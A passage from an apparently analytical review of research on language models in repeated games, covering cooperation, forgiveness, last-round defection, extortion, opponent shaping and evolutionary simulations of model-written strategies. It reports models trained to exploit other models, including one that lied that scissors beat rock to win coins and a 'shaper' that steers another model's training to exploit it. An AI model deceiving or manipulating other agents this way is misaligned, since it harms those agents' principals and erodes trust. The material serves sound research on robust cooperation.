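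GPT-4 never cooperated again after a script defected in the first round, even though the script cooperated from then on. This hardly changed when the researchers reworded the options, the currency or the cover story. Exploiting the other player earned 10 points a round in this version, and mutual cooperation earned 8. Because the script kept cooperating whatever GPT-4 did, GPT-4 collected 90 points instead of the 72 it would have earned by forgiving. When the researchers told GPT-4 the script's plan in advance, it defected in all ten rounds. A script that can't react is therefore a poor test of forgiveness, because players earn more by continuing to defect.

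The same problem affects *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024), which ran games of 100 rounds against opponents that defected at random. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were forgiving as long as the opponent defected less than 30% of the time, while Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the opponent always cooperated. Defecting always scores higher against a random opponent, because the opponent ignores the other player's moves. The prompt told the models to get as many points as possible in the long run, and Llama 3 came closer to doing so. The models answered most questions about the rules and the record of play correctly, so simple misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the difference.

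### Twenty-five models with the full record

Affonso's games, reported in April 2026, cover newer models and a wider range of opponents. The prisoner's dilemma had 13 scripted opponents, including always defect, suspicious tit-for-tat, a random player, and reverse tit-for-tat, which opens with defection and then does the opposite of the other player's last move. Anthropic's larger models cooperated in every round with always cooperate, but far less often with always defect.

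The most cooperative models were not the easiest to exploit. Four Claude models had the highest overall cooperation rates, between 69% and 72%, but cooperated only 4% to 9% of the time right after the other player defected. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) found Claude to be the most forgiving model after exploitation, so one might have expected higher rates here. Ministral 14B (24%), DeepSeek R1 (23%) and Llama 3.3 70B (22%) cooperated most often after a defection, but their overall cooperation rates were only 38%, 37% and 20%.

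Overall cooperation fell across generations of OpenAI's small models and rose across Google's Flash models, but the newest model in each series was the least likely to cooperate after a defection. OpenAI's overall cooperation rate went from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 39% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% for GPT-5 Mini, while Google's went from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. After a defection, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 18% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 3%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 11% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 0.3%.

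The larger models don't follow these trends neatly. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, up from 23% for GPT-5.3, while Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 36% of the time, down from 56% for Gemini 3 Pro. Defection rises from about 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 94% with GPT-5 Mini, so Affonso is mistaken in warning that a company switching from the first to the second would get a model that defects 33 times as often. The 33-fold change is the fall in cooperation between GPT-4o Mini and the smaller GPT-5 Nano.

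Affonso describes four main types of model, based on how often each cooperates after the other player's cooperation and after its defection.

- Strict reciprocators, including the Claude models and GPT-5.4, cooperate more than 60% of the time after cooperation and less than 10% after defection.
- Grudge-holders, the Gemini 3 models, also cooperate more than 60% of the time after cooperation, but less than 3% after defection.
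- Unconditional defectors, such as GPT-5 Nano, rarely cooperate after either.
- The only anti-reciprocator, Llama 3.3 70B, cooperates more after defection than after cooperation.

Most of the remaining models reciprocate, but less consistently.

The rates don't justify the name "grudge-holder". Tit-for-tat never cooperates right after a defection either, but it resumes as soon as the other player does. To detect a grudge, a tester has to check how a model treats a former defector who has started cooperating, and neither of Affonso's rates isolates those rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 77.5% of the time after the other player cooperated, but that figure includes the last round, in which the model always defected. Without the last round, the rate would be roughly 87%, which suggests that permanent grudges were uncommon.

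### What exploitation would earn

Affonso's two rates allow a rough estimate of whether an opponent would gain by exploiting each model. Suppose a model responds only to the other player's last move, cooperating with probability a after cooperation and b after defection. In a long game with the usual payoffs, an opponent who always cooperates averages 3a points per round, and one who always defects averages 1 + 4b. The last column below gives the chi = 3 extortioner's average, calculated with the earlier Markov chain method.

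| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Opponent earns by always cooperating | By always defecting | By extorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 2.78 | 1.18 | 1.29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 2.51 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | 2.02 | 1.73 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | 1.94 | 1.19 | 1.23 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% | 1.52 | 1.91 | 1.87 |
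| Ministral 14B | 48.3% | 24.1% | 1.45 | 1.96 | 1.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 0.43 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.06 | 1.04 | 1.03 |

An opponent does best by cooperating with the first four models and defecting against the other four, though defecting against GPT-5 Nano gains it almost nothing. Extortion is never the most profitable of the three strategies. Claude Opus 4.6 would limit the extortioner to 1.29 points per round but average only 1.10 itself, because the two would spend most of the game defecting against each other.

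These estimates rest on crude assumptions. Affonso's rates combine ten cooperation games, only four of them versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The frontier models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, played each script only once per game, so Opus 4.6's 4.5% is about 8 rounds out of 179. More importantly, a model might not keep to the same two rates against an extortioner. If it noticed that cooperating more often raised its own score, it might start giving in, and ten-round games against simple scripts provide little evidence about whether it would.

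### The last round

All of Affonso's prompts gave the number of rounds. The table shows how often six models cooperated in the last two rounds of the ten-round games, averaged over all opponents.

| Model | Round nine | Round ten |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 0% |

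Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did not visibly change their behavior as the end of the game approached. People in similar experiments typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that these Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that they may not reason backwards from the end of the game. A failure to reason backwards better fits the older Claude Sonnet 4, which defected in one-round games but cooperated in the last round of ten-round games.

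None of the 13 scripts cooperates until the last round and then defects. The games therefore show which models can be exploited in the last round, but not how often this would succeed. Opus 4.6's 57% last-round cooperation rate includes matches in which the opponent had been defecting and the model had stopped cooperating. Opus 4.6 would probably cooperate more often than that with an opponent that had cooperated for the previous nine rounds. Gemini 3 Pro plays much like such an opponent, but Affonso's frontier models never played each other. GPT-5 did exploit its partners by defecting in the last round in Pal and colleagues' live games.

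When every round has equal stakes, this mistake does the least harm of the three. It would do much more harm in a series of transactions where the last was the largest.

### Two tournaments and a missing test

Tournaments with many strategies may include matches between language models and extortioners. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a tournament against 240 classical strategies. Games had either a known length of 50 rounds or an uncertain length with a stopping probability of 0.05. The models matched or outperformed the best classical strategies, and moved towards defection against opponents that defected often. They accumulated wins more slowly against adaptive strategies, which Singh and colleagues take as a hint that such opponents can exploit patterns in the models' play.

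Stewart and Plotkin's tournament showed, however, that the number of matches a player wins is a poor guide to how many points it scores. A player also finishes a match ahead only by defecting more often than its opponent, so the steady growth in wins that Singh and colleagues report is hard to reconcile with their description of the models as generous.

In another experiment, the opponent changed strategy partway through the game. When a cooperator turned into a defector, the models' cooperation immediately fell by about 20%, then slowly recovered. If the opponent was still defecting, the recovery is an example of the first mistake in the table at the start of this section, although Singh and colleagues describe it as a return to "a balanced response".

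Singh and colleagues' comparison of models with people is unreliable. Their results table lists the best model as adapting in 3.7 rounds and ten human volunteers in 5.4, but they write in the introduction that the models adapted more slowly than people. The table also lists an average payoff of 4.25 for a model that cooperated 81.4% of the time, but with the payoffs they used, a player who cooperates that often can average at most 3.37 points per round.

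The 240 strategies may well have included an extortioner. Axelrod, a public software library for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, contains over 230 strategies, and its *overview of strategies* lists Extort-2, the chi = 2 extortioner from Stewart and Plotkin's tournament. But Singh and colleagues don't list their strategies or give separate scores against extortioners. They also don't name the language models, so we can't tell which generation of models the results apply to.

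The preprint *Do LLMs Possess Strategic Intelligence?* describes tournaments with 28 agents: 12 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, 13 standard strategies and three learning algorithms. Over the five phases of the tournaments, more successful agents became more common. Most of the models kept cooperating at high rates even when games were so short that theory predicts defection. Only GPT-5-mini adjusted its play to a game's expected length. The abstract doesn't identify the 13 strategies or report any result against an extortioner.

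The finding about GPT-5-mini suggests that its 6% cooperation rate in Affonso's experiment, where it was an "unconditional defector", may partly reflect the rules. Affonso's games had an announced end, so backward induction would lead a player to defect from the start. The model might cooperate more in a game with no known end.

Affonso's scripts did not include an extortioner. No published experiment appears to match a ZD extortioner against a language model and report both scores, so the available evidence on whether models give in to extortion is indirect, from calculations and simpler opponents.

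### Newer models in late 2026

Experiments from October and November 2026 used more recent models, though not the strongest ones available by the end of the year. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 with counterparts that followed set strategies. The models' cooperation depended on the counterpart's strategy, reputation and facial expressions. One model wrote that its choice showed "I will not tolerate exploitation and will respond to defection with defection" and gave the counterpart a reason to start cooperating again, which sounds like bargaining.

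A model's explanation is weak evidence of why it made a move. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), players could apologise and pay compensation after exploiting each other, and some models described defection in terms of cooperation and rebuilding trust. The models also differed greatly in how they responded to being exploited.

| Model | Defected after exploitation |
|---|---|
| Mistral | 59 of 60 trials |
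| Gemini | 39 of 60 trials |
| Claude | 28 of 60 trials |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 60 trials |

Compensation may explain much of GPT-5.5's apparent willingness to put up with exploitation. After exploiting the other player, GPT-5.5 paid compensation in 29 of 30 trials, and both players cooperated next in all 29. Forgiving a player who has paid compensation is different from cooperating with one who keeps defecting. Mistral's result is also ambiguous, because a single move after the defection isn't enough to tell a brief punishment from a permanent one.

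*When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) placed persistent defectors in five-round games with three language models, including GLM-4.7. Cooperation and average payoffs were lower with the defectors present for all three models. But the cooperation rate includes the defectors' own moves, so it would fall even if their victims never retaliated. The payoffs of individual pairs would better show whether victims retaliated, because a defector and a victim who keeps cooperating earn an average of 2.5 points per player each round, while two defectors average 1.

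Scripted opponents may give steadier results than matches between models. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models the same strategic persona in different formats. Changing the format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 75 percentage points when two copies played each other, but by an average of 27 points against four scripted strategies, including always defect. Format also mattered less against the scripts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it mattered more for DeepSeek V3.2.

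Even a consistent result only partly predicts how a model will behave elsewhere. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* found marked differences between model families in forgiveness and exploitation. Its prediction method, which uses five to ten test scenarios per model, explained about half of the variation in how models behaved in new scenarios.

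## Whether a model that learns can be trained into being exploited

Press and Dyson's warning was about opponents that adapt, and a language model can adapt in two ways. During a game, it can respond to the moves listed in its prompt without changing its weights, the numbers set by training. Its developer can also keep training it on the games it plays, which changes the weights and may change how it treats every later partner.

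An exploiter's effect on a model with fixed weights lasts only as long as the prompt. But every copy of that model starts each game the same way, so an exploiter can practise against it and reuse whatever works. A model that keeps training is harder to practise against, but an opponent that influences what it learns can do lasting damage.

### Exploiting a model with fixed weights

A player that adapts only during the game can still be extorted. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks, much simpler than language models, on 100-round games against randomly drawn memory-one strategies. The networks learned to work out what kind of opponent they faced and move towards the best reply within a single game. The researchers then froze one of these networks and trained a new network against it, which learned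 to extort it. The extortioner averaged about 0.9 points with one training method and 1.25 with another. Mutual cooperation was worth 1 point in this version of the game, so only the second method did better than steady cooperation.

Language models may share this weakness, since the best reply to an extortioner is to give in. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that off-the-shelf reasoning models can, without further training, predict an opponent from its past moves and eventually settle on a best reply.

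A bargaining game provides more direct evidence. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) had two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each player privately holds rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. They exchange messages, then propose at the same time how many coins to take. The two average 50 points each per round if the player who values the coins more always gets them all, and 27.5 if both always demand everything.

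The researchers trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, to maximise its own score against a frozen copy of OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B. After about 50 training steps, the small model was exploiting the large one. For example, it sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. The same approach worked against GPT-5 Nano in the single run they could afford. Both exploited models were set to low reasoning effort, and neither is close to the strongest models of late 2026, so a more careful model might not be exploited in the same way.

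### How a shaper steers a learner

When the victim keeps training, an opponent can aim at the training itself. Opponent shaping means playing so as to steer what another player learns. It usually involves a naive learner, which treats its opponent as a fixed part of the environment, and a shaper, which does not. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, introduced a version for language models called ShapeLLM. It works as follows:

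1. The two models play an episode of 20 rounds.
2. The naive learner updates its weights to make the moves that scored well in that episode more likely.
3. They play again. The shaper's prompt includes a running count of outcomes since the first episode, which gives it indirect evidence of how the learner is changing.
4. After five episodes, which make up one trial, the shaper updates its own weights to raise its total score over all 100 rounds.

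The longer scoring period makes steering worthwhile. Suppose a player earns 3 points for mutual cooperation, 4 for exploiting a cooperator and 1 for mutual defection. Cooperating with a cooperator for a whole episode earns 20 points less than defecting. If that keeps the learner cooperating through the next episode, the shaper can defect then and earn 80 points instead of 20. The shaper's training counts both the loss and the later gain, whereas a naive learner's training would count only the loss because it scores each episode separately.

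Opponent shaping began in 2018 with LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), in which simple learning agents explicitly modeled how their moves would affect an opponent's next update. Its 2022 successor, M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping), did not use such a model. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how such agents rediscovered known game-theoretic strategies on their own, including zero-determinant extortion.

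### The ShapeLLM experiments

Garcia Segura and colleagues used Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, for both players. The payoffs differed slightly from the usual ones:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

After training, each pair played 100 games. The table gives average points per round over five training runs.

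| Training set-up | First player | Naive learner |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Naive learner with extra information | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shaper | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Shaper, learner starts about 75% cooperative | 3.99 | 0.01 |
| Shaper, learner starts about 50% cooperative | 3.95 | 0.04 |
| Shaper, learner starts about 25% cooperative | 3.98 | 0.07 |
| Shaper, prompt shows the payoffs as a table | 3.50 | 0.53 |
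| Shaper, prompt lists the actions in reverse order | 3.99 | 0.02 |

The averages of 3.96 and 0.10 imply that the shaper defected against a cooperating opponent in about 97% of rounds. No extortioner can enforce such a split. With these payoffs, even the greediest extortioner averages less than 3.67 points per round, and its victim averages at least 1, the payoff for mutual defection. Giving in to an extortioner earns the victim more than defecting would, but ShapeLLM's victim had no such reason to cooperate, since it could have earned at least 1 point per round by always defecting.

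The victim probably kept cooperating because this kind of learner can only reinforce moves it tries. Once it cooperates almost every time, it rarely defects, so it rarely gets the higher score that would reinforce defecting. Something similar happened when the researchers listed the actions in reverse order. Both models began by cooperating about 99% of the time, and in some runs they kept doing so until the researchers added a bonus for trying other moves. The final scores come from games played after training ended, so they can't show whether the victim would eventually have recovered.

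The shaper reached this point in three phases. In the first, it cooperated often, then cut its cooperation sharply. In the second, it held its cooperation steady, which kept the learner cooperating. In the third, it slowly reduced its cooperation until it was defecting almost all the time. When learners started out less cooperative, the shaper cooperated for longer before exploiting them.

The "extra information" row is a control in which one naive learner's prompt included a count of the outcomes so far in the episode. Both players still ended in mutual defection. Garcia Segura and colleagues conclude that extra information alone does not produce shaping. That is reasonable, but the control's count restarted each episode, whereas the shaper's ran through the whole trial. The shaper also had a learning rate one tenth of its victim's, while both players in the control learned at the victim's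 rate. Slower adaptation may therefore explain part of the shaper's advantage, as it did in Hilbe and colleagues' simulation of hosts and symbionts.

The method works on learners with different starting policies, but the researchers trained new shapers for each kind of learner and adjusted some of the training settings. The results therefore don't show that one trained shaper can exploit them all.

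Shaping can also help the other player. In one variant, the shaper received 6 points for mutual cooperation instead of 3, while the learner's payoffs stayed the same. Two naive learners again ended at 1 point each, but a learner paired with a shaper averaged 2.86, close to the 3 points for full cooperation. In the stag hunt, where both players do best if they coordinate on the riskier choice, a shaper raised both players' averages from 1.30 to 3.96. But when the researchers rewarded the shaper for the two players' combined points, the shaper cooperated at equilibrium while its opponent defected.

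These results all come from one model with about two billion parameters, which chose each move by producing a single letter. Every game had two players with two options each, and the players could not talk. Conversation could make shaping easier, since a shaper could make promises, or harder, since a learner could ask about its partner's intentions.

No replication with larger language models appears to have followed. The closest later work is *MAGE* (2026), in which Yang, Xu and colleagues trained language model agents over several episodes to score well in the final one. Each agent's prompt included past games and the agent's own reflections. This method teaches an agent to study an opponent and then exploit it, which is a different skill from steering the opponent's training.

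### Training for cooperation that resists exploitation

Ordinary training does not produce robust cooperators. Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to maximise their own scores while playing against themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model cooperated some of the time at first, then drifted towards defection. Models in the coin game also ended up greedy, and claimed all the coins even though they had reported their hands truthfully to each other.

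One possible remedy is to reward the model for something other than its own points. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, fine-tuned Gemma-2-2b on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards based on moral theories. The model trained mainly against tit-for-tat and another learning model, and in additional experiments against random players, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. The main test opponent played at random.

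A model given a utilitarian reward, equal to the two players' combined points, learned to cooperate whatever the opponent did. With the usual payoffs, cooperating with a defector gives the pair 5 points and defecting gives it 2, so the model earns more reward by being exploited. A model with a deontological reward, which penalised defecting against a player who had just cooperated, mostly defected after a defection. The second model is safer, but neither faced an extortioner or an opponent trained to exploit it.

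Piche and colleagues' results suggest what such an opponent would do to the utilitarian model. In the coin game, models they also trained on combined points averaged 49.9 points with each other, almost the maximum. Against models trained on their own points, they averaged 17.5, while their opponents averaged 50.6. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) mentions earlier studies that raise the same concern, that ethical constraints can encourage cooperation but may make models easier to exploit.

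Piche and colleagues' own solution adapts an algorithm called Advantage Alignment, which builds reciprocity into training. Let a(t) be the model's advantage in round t, meaning how much better than average its subsequent score turned out, and let b(t) be the same for its opponent. Standard training reinforces the move in round t in proportion to a(t). Advantage Alignment uses

a(t) + beta × gamma × b(t) × [gamma × a(t − 1) + gamma² × a(t − 2) + …],

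where beta sets the strength of the extra term and gamma makes older rounds count for less. If the model has done well recently, the extra term reinforces moves that help the opponent. If it has done badly, the term reinforces moves that hurt the opponent. For example, suppose the model's advantage was −1 in the previous round, the only one so far, and its next move leaves the opponent with an advantage of −2. With beta = 0.5 and gamma = 0.9, the values used for the prisoner's dilemma, the retaliation earns extra credit of 0.45 × (−2) × (−0.9) = 0.81.

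In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained Qwen models cooperated with copies of themselves and with unconditional cooperators. They lost only the first round against unconditional defectors. The researchers also tested them in the coin game and in a game where players divide hats, books and balls without exchanging messages. The table gives average points per round.

| Game | Opponent | Trained model | Opponent's average |
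|---|---|---|---|
| Items, no messages | Its own copy | 109.8 | 109.8 |
| Items, no messages | Unconditional cooperator | 134 | 102.7 |
| Items, no messages | Unconditional defector | 82.0 | 86.5 |
| Coins | Its own copy | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Coins | Model trained on combined points | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Coins | Model trained on its own points | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Defectors gained only a small lead. The models did take advantage of unconditional cooperators, so resisting exploitation did not stop them from exploiting others.

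The researchers repeated the procedure that had beaten GPT-OSS-120B, training a new model to maximise its own score against a frozen Advantage Alignment model. This time the new model learned to cooperate, because no other strategy scored higher. This is a more demanding test than any fixed script, since the new model could search for weaknesses the testers had not thought of.

The method is not yet reliable. In each of the two dividing games, two of the eight training runs ended at or near the scores for constant defection. With the same settings on another model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs in the coin game broke down and produced malformed text.

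These models were also frozen during the tests, so the results don't show whether they could resist a shaper while still learning. Training with Advantage Alignment would be hard to continue after deployment, because its formula requires the opponent's advantages and a stranger has no reason to reveal its payoffs.

Testing a model that keeps learning would mean training exploiters against its way of learning as well as its current strategy. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for small neural networks in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. They trained a rule that updates an agent's strategy from its own experience, without access to the opponent's payoffs or strategy. In each of six rounds, they froze the rule, trained an exploiter to score as highly as possible while the agent kept learning, and added that exploiter to the opponents they next trained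 the rule against.

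## Whether cooperative models survive selection in small populations

Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common within one model. Copying can also spread it across a market, because users can switch to aggressive agents if those agents visibly earn more than cooperative ones. Several researchers have simulated this process in populations of 6 to 30 agents. Cooperative strategies written by language models usually did well, but random errors removed most of their advantage.

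### Three attitudes and twelve agents

Willis and colleagues collected programs from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral) and three prompt styles, with 25 programs for each combination. The default style described the game in the language of game theory. The prose style disguised it as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation. The refine style had the model criticise its default strategy and rewrite it.

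Each population had 12 agents, and each agent had an attitude instead of a fixed program. An aggressive agent, for example, drew one of the 25 aggressive programs at random for every 1,000-round match. The population then evolved through a Moran process, in which an agent's chance of being copied depended on its total payoff against the other eleven. Each copy kept its parent's attitude, and a run ended when all 12 agents had the same attitude.

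The neutral benchmark for each attitude, meaning how often it would win by chance alone, is its share of the starting population. For aggressors, this is 33% when the population starts with four agents per attitude and 67% when it starts with eight aggressors, two cooperators and two neutral agents (8:2:2). The table shows how often aggressors won in 100 runs per case. In the noisy games, each move had a 10% chance of flipping.

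| Aggressors' share of wins | Even start | Even start, noise | 8:2:2 | 8:2:2, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-4o, default | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| GPT-4o, refined | 19% | 28% | 49% | 63% |
| GPT-4o, prose | 13% | 23% | 35% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refined | 16% | 37% | 50% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prose | 14% | 17% | 41% | 61% |

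Without noise, aggressors won less often than chance predicts in every case except one, where GPT-4o's default strategies started from 8:2:2. The payoffs explain this exception. Against aggressors, GPT-4o's aggressors averaged 1.81 points per round and its cooperators 1.55. Against cooperators, aggressors averaged 2.09 and cooperators 3.00. With eight aggressors in the population, these differences almost cancel out. An aggressor averages 1.943 points and a cooperator 1.944, so selection initially favours neither and the outcome depends mostly on luck.

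Starting shares are the right benchmark only because this process copies attitudes unchanged. When copying also alters the agents, a tester needs a control run without selection. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had 20 Claude agents answer arithmetic problems, and created new agents by having Claude rewrite the prompts of existing ones. In the control, where they removed agents at random, average accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant, but without the control, a tester could easily have mistaken it for an effect of selection.

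### Eight newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 500 runs per case. With an even starting split and no noise, cooperators won more often than either of the other two attitudes in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt style.

That count is less informative than it sounds. In the other two combinations the neutral strategies came first, once by only four runs out of 500, and neutral strategies often play almost exactly like cooperative ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.6's default prompt, for example, the two cooperated with each other in 99% of rounds, so which of them took over was largely luck. The aggressors' results are better evidence. They won between 2% and 27% of runs, below the 33% benchmark in all 12 combinations.

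In a second study, *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. In the first study, each company's own model had turned its strategies into code, so differences between companies could partly reflect coding ability. The second study therefore used GPT-5.4 Mini to convert all the strategies. Cooperators came first in 6 of 12 combinations and neutral strategies in the other 6.

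This is not good evidence that Chinese models cooperate less. When DeepSeek V4 converted about a tenth of the strategies instead, the count rose from 6 to 9, while the aggressors' share of wins with the default prompt changed by at most 4 percentage points. The paper also compares its count with an uncorrected figure of 9 of 12 for the Western models. That figure rose to 10 after two of Gemini 3.1 Pro's sets, which had contained only 21 and 7 strategies, were completed to 75 each.

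Averaged over prompt styles, the three groups of models gave strikingly similar results without noise.

| Aggressors' average share of wins | Even start | Even start, noise | 8:2:2 | 8:2:2, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 33.3% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.3% | 22.7% | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| Four newer Western models | 12.9% | 28.8% | 41.8% | 64.5% |
| Four Chinese models | 12.5% | 34.9% | 42.4% | 68.2% |

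In the first study, Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the outcome correlated most strongly with which company made the model, but prompt style seems to matter at least as much. From the 8:2:2 start without noise, aggressors won an average of 24% of runs with the default prompt and 51% with each of the other two. The four models' averages ranged only from 32% to 53%, and the two Google models differed noticeably from each other in several cases.

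### What noise takes away

Chance alone would give aggressors 67% of runs from the 8:2:2 start. With noise, they won 52% to 77% with the newer Western models and 55% to 80% with the Chinese ones. On average, noise removed the cooperators' advantage without giving aggressors much of one.

Some cases do differ from chance, given a sampling error of about 2 percentage points with 500 runs. Among the Western models, only Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressors clearly won more often than the chance benchmark, with 77% under the prose prompt and 73% under the refined one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 70% under the prose prompt is too close to the benchmark to distinguish from chance. GPT-5.4 Mini's default aggressors won only 52%, so its cooperators kept some of their advantage.

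Willis and colleagues suggest that noise can mask aggression, because a player can't tell a deliberate defection from an accidental one and so has less reason to retaliate. Their payoffs support this for the prose prompt. Noise raised what aggressors earned from cooperators by 0.24 points per round for GPT-4o and 0.18 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but lowered what cooperators earned from each other by only 0.08 and 0.13.

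With the default prompt, the main problem was that cooperators cooperated less with each other. When playing each other, GPT-4o's cooperators fell from 3.00 to 2.62 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 2.99 to 2.07. Aggressors gained less than a tenth of a point against either model's cooperators. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger have the same weakness, since copies of either strategy do badly with each other after a mistake.

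Noise had a large effect on Qwen3-Max's results. Without noise, its default aggressive programs, which practically never cooperated, won 1% of runs from an even start and 19% from an 8:2:2 start. With noise, they won 44% and 77%. Qwen's default strategies therefore resisted takeover only without noise, although Zúñiga Bolívar groups Qwen with Kimi as resistant.

A 10% error rate is high, since it flips at least one move in about one round in five. Agents that make fewer mistakes might keep more of the cooperators' advantage. But the newer models lost most of that advantage even though they wrote separate strategies for the noisy games and so could plan for errors.

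### Why refining helps aggressors

Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its own strategy usually brings the payoffs of aggressive strategies closer to those of cooperative ones. The rewritten aggressive strategies score higher because they cooperate more, which gets them out of long stretches of mutual defection. The table gives average points per round in games without noise.

| Player and opponent | GPT-4o, default | GPT-4o, refined | Claude Sonnet 4.6, default | Claude Sonnet 4.6, refined |
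|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressor against aggressor | 1.81 | 2.20 | 1.00 | 2.43 |
| Aggressor against cooperator | 2.09 | 2.57 | 1.89 | 2.82 |
| Cooperator against aggressor | 1.55 | 2.53 | 1.89 | 2.77 |
| Cooperator against cooperator | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.98 | 3.00 |

Zúñiga Bolívar measures the gap by dividing the aggressors' average payoff by the cooperators', counting all three attitudes equally as opponents. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, refining raised this ratio from 0.61 to 0.91. It rose in all eight newer models compared with the default prompt. GPT-5.4 Mini is the exception to the usual pattern, in which refined aggressors come closest to parity. Refining raised its ratio only from 0.45 to 0.58, while the prose prompt gave 0.83. Its refined cooperators won 70% of runs from an even start, the highest share in either of Zúñiga Bolívar's studies. (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 also had slightly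 lower ratios with refining than with prose.)

Willis and colleagues call the narrowing potentially dangerous because it makes aggression more viable. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, aggressors starting from 8:2:2 won 59% of runs after refining, compared with 12% before. But the refined aggressors were not very aggressive. A population of them averages 2.43 points per round, compared with 1.00 for default aggressors. If the other end states are worth about 3 points, refining lowers the expected payoff at the end of a run only from about 2.8 to 2.7.

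Gemini 2.5 Flash's prose strategies are more worrying. Aggressors won 65% of runs from the same start, and a population of aggressors averages only 1.29 points. They won partly because the cooperative programs defended themselves badly, averaging 0.985 points against aggressors when they could have secured 1 point by always defecting. A tester should therefore report what the winning agents earn as well as their attitude.

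### One aggressor among eleven cooperators

The even starting population sets three established groups against each other, and the 8:2:2 population tests whether a peaceful minority can recover. Neither tests whether cooperators can keep a newcomer out. A classic invasion test would place a single aggressor among eleven cooperators and compare how often it takes over with the neutral benchmark of 1/12, or 8.3%, the chance for a newcomer with no selective advantage or disadvantage.

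The published payoffs are enough to estimate the fixation probability with the earlier formula. A lone aggressor using GPT-4o's default strategies averages 2.09 points, while the eleven cooperators average 2.87, so the first ratio in the formula is 1.37. Calculating the remaining ratios, for two to eleven aggressors, gives a fixation probability of 2.8%. The table lists this case and several others.

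| Model and prompt | Chance that a lone aggressor takes over |
|---|---|
| Neutral benchmark | 8.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refined, with noise | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, refined | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o, default, with noise | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prose | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o, default | 2.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, default | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, default | 0.04% |

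Selection opposes the aggressive newcomer in every row, even for Gemini 2.5 Flash's prose strategies, which did so well when they started in the majority. At first the newcomer meets only cooperators, and it earns less from them than they earn from each other. The estimate treats average payoffs as fixed, but the simulations draw new programs for every match, which adds some randomness.

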